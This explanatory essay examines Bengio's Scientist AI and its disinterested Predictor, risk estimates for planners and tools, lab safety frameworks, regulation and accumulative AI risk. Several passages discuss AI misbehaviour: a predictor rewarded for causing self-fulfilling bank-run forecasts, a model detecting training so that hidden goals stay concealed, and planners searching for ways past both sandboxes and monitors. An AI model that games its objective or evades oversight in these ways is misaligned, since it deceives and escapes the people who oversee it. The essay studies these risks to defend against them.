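In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without trying to change it. Its two main parts are a world model, which generates theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

Suppose a town has a cluster of unexplained illnesses. The world model might give a probability of 60% to contaminated water, 30% to a new virus and 10% to a faulty batch of medicine. Someone then asks how likely new cases are if the town shuts off its water supply. If the answer is 10% under the water theory, 90% under the virus theory and 80% under the medicine theory, the inference machine weights each answer by the probability of its theory:

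0.6 × 10% + 0.3 × 90% + 0.1 × 80% = 41%

A system that adopted only the most likely theory would answer 10%, which could be a dangerous mistake. The same probabilities can also show which experiment would best distinguish between the theories. Bengio and colleagues therefore think that scientific discovery does not need agents that learn from rewards. They foresee using Scientist AI to help human scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and help researchers build more intelligent systems safely.

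"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" traces unwanted goals mainly to two training methods. A system that learns to imitate people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and a system that learns from rewards may seek power as a way to get more of them. The paper's proposed system, Scientist AI, would instead learn to explain its data. Its training objective would not depend on how its answers affected the world. The objective would also have a single best solution, the correct set of probabilities given the data, so more computing power should make the system more honest. As a further precaution, people could ask it about an imagined world in which it did not exist or could not affect anything.

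Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop the system. According to its web page *Research*, LawZero wants to make an AI system as intelligent as possible while limiting the other two components of agency, goal-directedness and affordances.

The single best solution is only partly reassuring, because real training never reaches it. A system could be accurate almost everywhere and still give wrong answers in the few places where a hidden goal would require them.

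### What the Predictor learns and what the scaffold does

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to deal with these imperfect systems. They focus on one component, the Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. They call it "disinterested", meaning that training gives it no stake in which outcomes its answers bring about.

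The target of training is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach after taking all the data into account:

$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Here Q is the Predictor's answer, y is the statement and x is the context. D<sub>n</sub> is a fixed dataset of n observations, and P<sub>0</sub> is the prior, or how probable each explanation was before considering the data. The prior should favour simple explanations and be neutral about everything else. An answer that is honest in this sense can still be wrong if the data are poor.

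Before training, developers would relabel the data to separate facts from claims, a step that Bengio and colleagues call contextualisation. In their example, a Flat Earth Society web page states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The dataset would record only that the society made this claim in 2025. The truth of the claim would be a separate, hidden variable, and the Predictor would estimate its probability from everything else it has learned. Similarly, if a robot in a novel refuses to let anyone switch it off, the Predictor would learn that a novelist wrote the refusal, whereas a language model trained on the raw text would learn to produce more lines like it.

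A second trained component, the Explainer, suggests hidden facts that might bear on a question. The Predictor estimates how likely each suggestion is and averages over the possibilities. People can read the suggestions to get some idea of where an answer came from.

The scaffold selects which questions to put to the Predictor and which answers to release. It also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it has the Predictor estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the release. If releasing the answer would raise the probability too much, the scaffold withholds it. This assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which would not be true of a tsunami warning.

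The scaffold may therefore choose an answer based on its consequences, but developers must never train or select a Predictor based on the consequences of its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this requirement consequence invariance. The Predictor can learn to forecast what its answers would cause, but developers may not reward it for causing one thing rather than another. They also may not save several versions during training, release them all and keep the one with the best record.

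### A forecast that causes a bank run

The ban on keeping the version with the best record may look excessive, since accuracy is what everyone wants from a predictor. But a forecast can help to make itself true. Imagine a shaky bank whose depositors all follow the forecasts of a famous AI system. If the system publishes nothing, the chance of a run on the bank this month is 25%. If it publishes a forecast, the chance depends on the number:

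| Published chance of a run | How depositors react | Actual chance of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | Most feel reassured | 5% |
| 20% to 60% | Cautious depositors withdraw their money | 40% |
| Above 60% | Almost everyone rushes to withdraw | 99% |

Three forecasts would be correct once published: 5%, 40% and 99%. In the notation of Bengio and colleagues, each satisfies the condition

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\tilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big)$$

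where q is the published number and "do" means that the scaffold actually publishes it.

Suppose developers reward a predictor for accuracy after publication, using the squared difference between its forecast and the result (1 for a run and 0 for no run). If a forecast q matches the true probability of a run once published, its average error is q(1 − q), which is 0.0475 for the 5% forecast, 0.24 for 40% and 0.0099 for 99%. The predictor gets the lowest average error by announcing a run that probably would not have happened otherwise, because a collapsing bank is easier to predict than a shaky one. Training can produce this behavior even if the predictor does not plan it or know anything about banking. If developers release a cautious version and an alarmist version in many towns and keep the more accurate one, they will keep the alarmist version.

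A predictor that ignores its own influence would estimate the chance of a bank run as if nobody were going to read the forecast, so its forecast would be 25%. It could not improve its score by causing a run. But publishing that figure would worry cautious depositors and raise the chance to 40%, so the forecast would be too low.

The 2026 design accounts for the Predictor's influence without rewarding it for using that influence. The Predictor estimates what would happen after each possible announcement, and the scaffold chooses among the three correct forecasts using a rule that people can inspect. If the rule is to prefer the least harm, the scaffold chooses the 5% forecast.

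| System | Published forecast | Chance of a run afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for accuracy after publication | 99% | 99% |
| Ignores its own influence | 25% | 40% |
| Forecasts its influence, and the scaffold prefers the least harm | 5% | 5% |

The guardrail would also help if it withheld any forecast that at least doubled the odds of a run. If the scaffold published nothing, those odds would be 1 to 3. Publishing the 40% forecast would double them to 2 to 3, and publishing the 99% forecast would multiply them by 297, so the guardrail would block both. It would allow the 5% forecast.

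Publishing the 5% forecast still changes the future, since it calms depositors who might have panicked. The design leaves the choice of forecast to code that an auditor can read, but a scaffold with a bad rule could choose 99% instead. Sometimes no forecast is correct once published, for instance if a high forecast would make the central bank rescue the bank and a low one would not. The scaffold then has to choose a number that is close to correct.

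### The safety argument and its assumptions

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, even behind the guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm above a limit that its designers set. They compare Predictors that have about the same training error, and prove that

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

R<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group with similar error, before training has any effect. C<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies the share by no more than 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training can multiply the share by a billion, the upper limit on that chance is 100%, so the theorem does not rule out a dangerous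 Predictor.

The proof is short, so the safety argument depends on whether the two numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R<sub>shell</sub> to be tiny because serious harm would require many mistakes that fit together. They imagine a Predictor used as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 healthy users, it might have to misjudge 100 crucial replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

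They call this figure illustrative and say that the theorem does not assume independence. But without independence, the share could be much larger. A Predictor that wrongly considered flattery harmless might misjudge thousands of replies for the same reason. If 1% of Predictors held this belief, the share that made most of the mistakes could be close to 1%. Training should correct the belief if the data contradict it. Otherwise, even the ideal posterior might make the same mistake, and the theorem does not cover the resulting harm.

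The full argument needs several assumptions:

- Dangerous Predictors are rare among Predictors with similar training error.
- Training does not happen to favour them.
- Nothing in training rewards or penalises a Predictor for the consequences of its answers.
- Nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the result.
- The guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable if it used the ideal probabilities.

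Consequence invariance is meant to support the second assumption, but it does not rule out every kind of steering. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast affects which way it goes. A Predictor that fully met the formal condition could still push the number towards zero. It could not push the number towards 10 from both sides, because any pull towards 10 would come with an equal pull towards −10 on the other side of zero. Bengio and colleagues accept that a partly trained Predictor will almost certainly break the condition, so they impose it on the training process instead.

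The theorem does not cover misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberately corrupted data, groups of interacting Predictors, or agents that developers build on top of a Predictor. It also does not show that the ideal probabilities would reveal every serious hazard. The paper describes what contextualisation must achieve but gives no algorithm for it, and correctly relabelling most of the world's text would be a huge task.

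### Could goals arise anyway?

A strong predictor has to model planners to predict what they will do. To forecast a general's next move, for example, it may have to work out which moves would succeed, and the network would then contain machinery for doing this. The worry is that this machinery might start to influence answers on other subjects, without anyone having rewarded this.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden planner would face several obstacles. It would have no memory from one question to the next. Its false answers would have to be consistent with each other and with the Explainer's suggestions. People can read those suggestions, and training penalises them when they do not fit together. The planner would also have to arise by accident, because training would not reward its success.

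The best of these replies is that the system gets no reward for success. This is an advantage over agents that learn from rewards, because their training directly favours whatever gets results. The argument from rarity is weaker, because a single hidden goal would make thousands of mistakes fit together. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it internally represents, some of which might never appear in words.

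Researchers could test the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar error. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would support it only weakly, since the search might have missed them.

### Harmful requests and agentic scaffolds

An honest predictor would also answer a terrorist's questions honestly. It could explain which changes would make a virus spread faster and, unlike a narrow tool, how to buy the equipment and avoid the police. Bengio and colleagues said in 2025 that preventing this would take technical guardrails, good security and laws. That is a reasonable reply for a system that its developer keeps on its own computers, but the guardrails are separate from the Predictor, so somebody who stole the weights could run the Predictor without them.

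A user could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by putting it inside a loop like Tallinn's master program. The 2026 paper accepts that a system can be agentic even if its Predictor is not, and that a scaffold may consult an untrusted agent for ideas. It argues that the goals would be written in the scaffold, where people could inspect them, instead of hidden in learned weights.

*AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with a scaffold that proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the likely consequences, and the deployment software compares the forecasts with preset safety limits. Depending on the result, it can allow the action, ask for more checks or human approval, or switch to a safer alternative.

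Bengio and colleagues point out that checking each action separately may not be enough. Suppose a guardrail allows any action that raises the odds of a disaster by no more than 5%. If an agent takes 100 such actions and their effects multiply, the odds rise by a factor of 1.05<sup>100</sup>, or about 131. One remedy is to divide a risk budget for the whole job among the actions. But a scaffold could split a job into smaller ones with separate budgets, so somebody would have to decide what counts as one job.

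An agent whose goals are written in readable code is easier to inspect, but its goals may still be bad. A scaffold told to maximise a company's profits would have the same reasons to seek power as any other planner, and it would be safer only to the extent that the guardrail caught its dangerous plans. The Predictor therefore still counts as a general system without goals, while the combined system may belong with the strategic planners.

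### Could it compete with agents?

Companies under commercial pressure to use agents may have little interest in a system that only answers questions. Bengio and colleagues reply that a scaffold can search databases, run code and use other tools on the Predictor's behalf, as long as nobody trains the Predictor on the results of its own actions. They also argue that contextualised data are ordinary text with extra labels, so a good Predictor should in principle be able to do whatever a language model does.

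LawZero's design would be expensive. Existing language models have already learned to imitate people, so LawZero would have to train a competitive system from scratch on relabelled data. The Explainer may also have to propose several sets of possible explanations for a single question, which takes extra computing power.

The guardrail is a more promising product, because companies that use agents could buy it and keep their agents. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues hoped that governments would agree more easily on limits for dangerous agents if people could get many of the same benefits more safely. Their hope is plausible for scientific research, but less so for trading or war, which reward speed.

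### What LawZero has built and tested

Nearly all the work described above is theoretical. The 2025 proposal is a research plan, and the 2026 paper contains definitions, proofs and informal arguments but no experiments. Its list of future work includes testing contextualisation and checking that the Predictor is not overconfident.

The one experiment on LawZero's research page used existing language models. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters while the models processed one sentence of a text. The researchers either switched off some of the activity, as developers sometimes do during training, or added random noise, then asked the models which sentence had been disturbed. All of the models could easily detect and locate the disturbance, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from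 examples to tell the two kinds apart.

These results concern the problem Scientist AI is supposed to solve. The researchers suggest that a model might be able to recognise from its own activity that it is in training, which would make it easier for a model with hidden goals to behave well only during training. The experiment does not show whether a Predictor trained on contextualised data would lack goals, or how accurate it would be.

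LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale. In September, BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reported that the two governments were providing 300 million Canadian dollars, though LawZero (2026) announced "up to" that amount. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

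Researchers could run some informative experiments before the system is finished. Bengio and colleagues suggest training an ordinary language model further on contextualised data with their objective, then comparing its safety and reasoning with those of standard models. Researchers could also ask such a model pairs of questions, one about whether a claim is true and the other about whether a particular person would say it. If the model gave the same answers to both, it would still be imitating people.

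## How the classification changes risk estimates and safeguards

Two analysts can agree about how dangerous strategic planners and narrow tools would be and still disagree about the overall risk, because they expect different kinds of system to do most of the important work. Suppose one analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that planners will dominate advanced AI and a 20% chance that tools will. She puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 6% if planners dominate and 1.5% if tools do. These figures are invented. Her overall estimate is:

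0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 1.5% = 5.1%

The match with Carlsmith's 2021 estimate is a coincidence. A colleague who accepts her 6% and 1.5%, but thinks planners and tools are equally likely to dominate, gets a lower figure:

0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 1.5% = 3.75%

His estimate is about a quarter lower than hers, although they agree about the danger of each kind of system. Moving ten percentage points from planners to tools lowers the total by 0.45 points, a tenth of the gap between the 6% risk for planners and the 1.5% risk for tools. If the two risks were closer, it would matter less which kind of system dominated.

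### What the sum leaves out

The sum treats the two worlds as alternatives, but a world with planners would also contain narrow tools. If the analyst's 6% covers only catastrophes that come from a planner's objectives, she also has to add the risk that people misuse tools in the same world. Planners could reduce that risk by speeding up work on vaccines, or increase it by operating difficult laboratory software for people who could not use it themselves. The table continues her invented example and assumes that the two risks are independent.

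| Effect of planners on misuse of tools | Risk from tools in a planner world | Total risk in a planner world | Overall risk if planners have an 80% chance of dominating | Overall risk if they have a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 1.5% | 7.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| Better defences | 0.5% | 6.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Easier misuse | 4.5% | 10.2% | 8.5% | 5.9% |

If she puts the chance of planners at 80%, her overall estimate ranges from 5.5% to 8.5% depending on how planners affect misuse. Lowering that chance to 50% would change the estimate by less than this in every row. At least in this example, she would learn more by studying how the two kinds of system interact than by arguing about which will dominate.

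The meaning of "dominate" is also unclear. Narrow tools could make up 99% of AI systems while a few planners ran the largest companies and armies, in which case counting the systems of each type would be a poor guide to the risk.

Some catastrophes involve both a strategic planner and a narrow tool, so an analyst may count them twice. Suppose there are 1,000 possible futures with planners. In 60, a planner's objectives lead to catastrophe, and in 15, a virus from a protein-design tool does. Adding these gives 75. But if five futures are in both groups because a planner used the tool to make the virus, only 70 end in catastrophe.

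Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, avoid this problem by putting each future in only one category. They classify futures in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all people. They first ask whether the deaths came from an intention to kill. If so, they ask whether the intention belonged to a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system, and choose the first category that fits.

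The order of the categories affects their relative sizes but not the total. If a government and its AI system both intended to kill, Critch and Tsimerman's rule counts that future under states, so the AI category is smaller than it would be if it came first. Their scheme also covers only deaths, so an estimate of existential risk based on it would miss futures in which people survived but permanently lost control.

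The sum also leaves out the misuse of general systems that have no goals of their own.

### Four strategic situations

The kind of system people expect affects what they should do, as well as their estimate of the risk. One way to organise the choices is to ask whether AI powerful enough to transform society will be agentic by default, and whether capable agents will seek power by default. Each of the four combinations of answers has its own recommendation.

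| | Agents seek power by default | Agents do not seek power by default |
|---|---|---|
| **Transformative AI is agentic by default** | Do not build it, because catastrophe is the default outcome. | Work with AI systems as collaborators, consider whether they have moral claims, and concentrate on other threats. |
| **Transformative AI is not agentic by default** | Do not build agents, and use other AI systems to develop defences in case somebody does. | Use AI systems as tools and concentrate on misuse and other threats. |

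The recommendation not to build agents is hard to carry out because a single developer could ignore it. As with access to weapons, the risk grows with the number of people involved. If 30 developers each had an independent 1% chance per year of building a dangerous agent, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be about 26%. The recommendation therefore includes defences as well as restraint.

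In this scheme, "tools" has a broader meaning than "narrow tools". The scheme assumes that transformative AI outperforms people at all important tasks, whether as a single system or a collection of services like Drexler's. A program that only designs proteins has no cell of its own, and people could misuse it in any of the four situations.

The present situation seems to fall between the rows. Developers can do a lot of useful work with systems that don't plan, but they also build agents because customers want them. The top row fits best if important tasks require agents, while the bottom row depends on there being no extra incentive to build them. If agents are unnecessary but profitable, companies would have to give up money to follow a rule against building them, and governments would probably have to enforce it.

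Whether an agent seeks power can also depend on where people use it, because the incentives that Carlsmith describes vary with the deployment. A developer therefore has some control over which category its agents belong in, and should not choose a strategy as though that category were fixed.

### How developers assess the same model twice

AI companies can assess a frontier model without first deciding whether it is a planner or a tool. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that one early tester left it to work on software overnight and said it stayed on task for more than 18 hours. The model is clearly more than a narrow tool, but people could also use it to get expert help with a weapon.

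Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates these dangers separately. It treats the model as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons (Anthropic's CB-1 level), but not new ones (CB-2). It says that several weaknesses still limit the model's ability to substitute for scarce human experts. Anthropic also considers the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low.

The two ratings need different evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its misalignment rating on several claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. These claims would not help determine whether a model can explain how to make a nerve agent. Anthropic also argues that most kinds of misalignment are less likely to lead to catastrophe when customers use a model than when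 the company uses it internally. The opposite is presumably true for weapons, because the people most likely to want one are outside the company.

The low rating deserves some caution because Anthropic was assessing its own products. The August report also came out before Opus 5.5, so the rating depends partly on the new model being similar to older ones. But according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), outside testers, including METR, also examined the model before its release.

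OpenAI also separates the routes to harm, though its documents do so differently. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three capabilities: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, abilities such as autonomous replication and bypassing safety mechanisms fall into research categories, where understanding or testing methods are less developed. The framework therefore set firmer thresholds for the most familiar forms of misuse than for many of the abilities a rogue planner would need.

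OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, by contrast, gives loss of control its own risk tiers alongside those for cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. By August, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

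The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has thresholds for misuse in weapons development, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It considers misalignment separately, based on whether a model understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, to undermine human control. This is close to Carlsmith's idea of strategic awareness.

| Document | Harm that people cause with a model | Harm from a model's own behaviour |
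|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card and Risk Report | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Misalignment |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | Mostly research categories, such as autonomous replication |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | Loss of control |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | Misalignment |

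All three companies also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. This capability does not fit neatly into either category, because faster research could help a reckless company overtake its rivals and could also produce a dangerous planner before anyone knows how to control it.

#### Routes to harm instead of kinds of system

These assessments suggest that the two categories sort routes to harm better than they sort systems. Opus 5.5 can contribute to a catastrophe by helping a person who wants one, or by pursuing an objective that nobody intended. A developer that classified it as a planner and considered only misalignment would miss the danger from people who misuse it.

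Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two forms of one model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Both forms have the same underlying abilities, so the difference in risk comes from what each will do and who can use it.

Classifying a system still helps rule out some routes to harm. The developer of a protein-design program need not investigate whether it is secretly planning to escape, which saves a lot of work. A general agent could cause harm by either route, so its developer has to consider both.

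Separate assessments can also miss combinations. Hacking ability matters for both misuse and misalignment, because a criminal can use it to attack a hospital and a misaligned agent can use it to break out of a test environment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that under version 2 of the framework, cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. A model with dangerous biological abilities triggered only security controls and protection against misuse. That makes sense if the main worry is a terrorist asking for instructions, but less if an agent can order materials and run experiments itself.

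### Safeguards for tools and planners

The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* divides safeguards into five kinds. Each can help against both routes, but in different ways. The illustrative examples below do not come from the Forum.

| Kind of safeguard | Against misuse of a tool | Against a misaligned planner |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on capability | Leave data on dangerous viruses out of training | Leave out details of how people monitor the system |
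| Alignment of behaviour | Little use if the tool cannot judge what a request is for | Train the system to accept correction |
| Detection and intervention | Screen requests and designs | Screen actions before the system carries them out |
| Control of access | Check who the users are | Restrict the system's own permissions |
| Wider defences | Prepare vaccines and screen orders for DNA | Secure the computers that the system might attack |

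The difference is clearest in access control, which guards against misuse by restricting who can use a system. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity requests from Opus 5.5 to an older model, Opus 4.8, and plans to give verified security professionals broader access. Biologists whose work triggers the safeguards can apply to a similar programme. But checking a biologist's identity does not stop a misaligned agent that she has given access to her laboratory's computers. To prevent that, the developer has to restrict what the agent can do.

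Screening blocks some requests from honest users. Anthropic says it temporarily chose a wider safety margin against attempts to get around Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards while it works to make its classifiers block fewer harmless requests. If a tool's safeguards are too strict, scientists may switch to an alternative without them, and developers would then be less likely to notice misuse.

Models that do well on alignment tests still need screening. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 achieved the best scores of any model to date on its automated alignment tests and was much less likely than recent models to exceed its authority. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the additional safeguards it has in normal use, it refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model evaluated. It also helped with the largest share of harmless and dual-use security tasks, so it may have refused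 less partly because it was more willing to help in general.

#### Restricting an agent

If a system might be a strategic planner, developers can limit its access to tools, require approval for risky steps and give it only short tasks. Anthropic has added a classifier that checks a coding agent's actions before they happen and a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach.

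OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the mix of safeguards changes over a model's life. During training, OpenAI is less certain of the model's alignment, so it relies more on isolation and monitoring. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. As a model gains access to the outside world, OpenAI relies more on its alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. Because of the July incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI decided not to rely on sandboxes alone.

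Several safeguards may still share a weakness. Suppose a sandbox fails to stop 1% of escape attempts and a monitor misses 10%. If these failures are independent, 0.1% of attempts will succeed unnoticed. But a planner that understood both safeguards could look for a method that defeated both, and 0.1% would then be far too low. Failure rates based on ordinary accidents don't account for this kind of search, so developers need to test their safeguards against systems that are trying to get past them.

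These precautions also cost money. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing overhead, according to Constantin. That seems modest if it prevents a serious incident, but a company that skipped the monitoring could sell its agents more cheaply. Limits on autonomy also make an agent less useful, so the commercial pressure to remove people from decisions also pushes companies to weaken these safeguards.

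Some protections are worth having whichever kind of system causes the harm. Better software security makes it harder for both a criminal and a rogue agent to break into a power station. Guarding a model's weights also helps against both.

### Which systems should the rules cover?

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed regulating AI systems according to their combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems high in all three would face the strictest rules, including strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they were not careless. He also proposed limits on the computing power used to train and run AI systems.

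A protein-structure predictor is highly intelligent in Aguirre's sense, but it is narrow and has little autonomy. A self-driving car has more autonomy but is also narrow. A general agent that can run a company for months combines intelligence, generality and autonomy, and Aguirre thinks the danger comes mainly from this combination. His scheme therefore allows powerful tools, and a developer could qualify a system for lighter rules by removing just one of the three properties.

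Aguirre's classification improves on a two-way division because it treats breadth and independence separately. But regulators who applied it mechanically would underestimate dangerous narrow tools. The world's best virus-design program might have only one of Aguirre's properties, so regulators would also need rules based on what a system can do. Autonomy is also hard to regulate at the point of sale, because a customer can later add something like Tallinn's master program.

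#### From Bletchley to the EU AI Act

Governments have recognised the danger from narrow models for several years. The 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, covered both highly capable general-purpose models and narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering. The summit's declaration also mentioned both but created no legal duties.

The European Union's AI Act creates duties, but its rules for general-purpose models exclude most narrow tools. These rules, which have applied since August 2025, cover models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As a rough guide, the European Commission asks whether training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> calculations and whether the model can generate language, or images or video from text. A large protein model might meet the computing threshold, but it would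 normally fail the second test because it generates molecules.

The strictest of these rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a hundred times the lower figure. A code of practice helps developers comply. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) notes that the code lists four systemic risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the same four areas. European rules thus recognise both misuse and loss of control, but mainly for general-purpose models.

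Narrow systems may fall under the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring or safety equipment in critical infrastructure, but protein design is not one of those uses. The Act also exempts systems and models built solely for scientific research, and systems used exclusively for military purposes. It would therefore usually not cover a biological design tool for researchers or a classifier that warns of nuclear attack.

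California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has a similar gap. It covers models that developers design for general use and train with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, so it excludes narrow biological models.

It would be better to close this gap by identifying dangerous abilities, such as designing viruses that evade immunity, and regulating the few narrow models that have them than by applying the same rules to every narrow model. Most are harmless, and many come from university laboratories that could not afford the paperwork expected of OpenAI. Governments can also regulate the materials. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA may stop an attack whichever program produced the design, and even if no AI was involved.

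### When harm builds up

A catastrophe that develops through many smaller failures fits neither the planner model nor the narrow-tool model well. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive risks, in which an abrupt event such as an AI takeover causes the catastrophe, with accumulative ones. In her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The disruptions include problems that people usually discuss separately from existential risk, such as disinformation, surveillance, job losses and insecure computer systems.

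Imagine that AI-written disinformation has destroyed trust in official announcements, and automation has left many people unemployed and angry. Hospitals and food suppliers rely on the same few AI systems. A cyberattack then interrupts food deliveries. Ten years earlier, people would have followed instructions and waited for repairs, but now they ignore the government and fight over supplies. No AI system has tried to take over, and the hackers may have wanted only a ransom.

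Kasirzadeh mostly discusses AGI and superintelligence, but she says her argument also applies to narrower systems with extreme abilities. To classify the example under planners or tools, an analyst would have to decide which of many systems was responsible, even though their combined effects caused the trouble.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, similarly argues that AI causes several kinds of harm, that these interact to do much more damage than they would separately, and that the combined harm is large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world and that change is slow enough for people to keep engaging with it. AI agents are common in his scenario, but none has the insatiable ambition of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary system that conquers the world to make more paperclips.

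An invented example shows why such harms are hard to add up. Suppose disinformation alone would cause 2 units of harm and cyberattacks alone would cause 3, but together they cause 12. Preventing disinformation would avoid 9 units, and preventing cyberattacks would avoid 10. These add up to 19, more than the total harm of 12, because both figures include the 7 units that come from the interaction. Bales warns about this kind of double counting. A table that gave each harm its own probability of catastrophe could also count the interaction twice, or leave it out.

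There are good reasons to doubt that accumulated harms would permanently destroy humanity's potential. Bales's example of a cyberattack, WannaCry, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. To destroy that potential, harms of this size would have to interact in ways that made them enormously worse, and people would have to fail to adapt for many years. Bales deliberately leaves out ways that AI might help, such as better cyber defence, and argues only that the scenario is plausible enough to deserve study.

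Countries often recover from disasters with help from places the disaster did not reach. If most of the world depended on the same fragile systems, much less help would be available. A global collapse would therefore be harder to reverse than a local one, though not necessarily impossible.

Critch and Tsimerman describe a different kind of gradual disaster, in which robots win legal rights, take over most jobs and become the majority of voters and consumers. Farmland becomes more valuable as a site for solar panels and machinery, and most people eventually starve. The robots can plan, but nobody in the story sets out to kill humanity. Aligning each robot with its owner's wishes might not prevent this, because the harm comes from markets and elections that no longer depend on people.

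Safeguards for these scenarios would include backup systems that work without AI, several independent suppliers for essential services, and laws that protect people's political power. Developers cannot provide most of these by restricting or aligning a single model.

### A classification with seven dimensions

Chin tries to describe such differences by classifying a risk along seven dimensions. He lists safeguards for many of the possible answers.

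| Dimension | Question | Example of a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Did somebody intend the harm? | Check customers' identities |
| Competency | Did the AI do something harmful well, or something useful badly? | Test for dangerous capabilities |
| Entity | Did people, AI or both cause the harm? | Develop AI that is not agentic |
| Polarity | Did it come from one agent or from interactions among several? | Map how agents interact |
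| Linearity | Did it follow a direct chain of events, or involve feedback and cascading failures? | Look for unsafe interactions across the whole system |
| Reach | Was the harm mostly confined to those involved, or did it spread to others? | Assess effects on outsiders |
| Order | Was it a direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier one? | Evaluate AI in real use |

The choice between planners and tools mostly concerns the entity and intent dimensions of Chin's scheme. The scheme can also describe the food-delivery example, in which several systems interact, failures spread, and earlier unemployment and mistrust cause some of the damage. Classifying the example this way draws attention to the connections between systems, where limits on a single model would be least useful.

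Adding dimensions to a classification does not necessarily make it more accurate. Chin labels the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as intentional, human-caused and direct, which is reasonable for a terrorist attack. But he also labels its reach as internalised, meaning the consequences fall mainly on those directly involved. That is hard to accept for an engineered virus, which would mostly kill people who were not involved. The label "intentional" would also be wrong if the virus escaped from a laboratory by accident.

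Chin's scheme is too detailed for a simple probability estimate. It has three options for entity and two for each of the other six dimensions, which makes 3 × 2<sup>6</sup> = 192 combinations, and nobody has the evidence to give each a sensible probability. Chin instead applies the dimensions to six broad risks and traces a specific path from hazard to harm for each. A short list with a rule against double counting, like Critch and Tsimerman's, is more practical for estimating total risk. Chin's dimensions are more useful for deciding where to intervene in a particular scenario.
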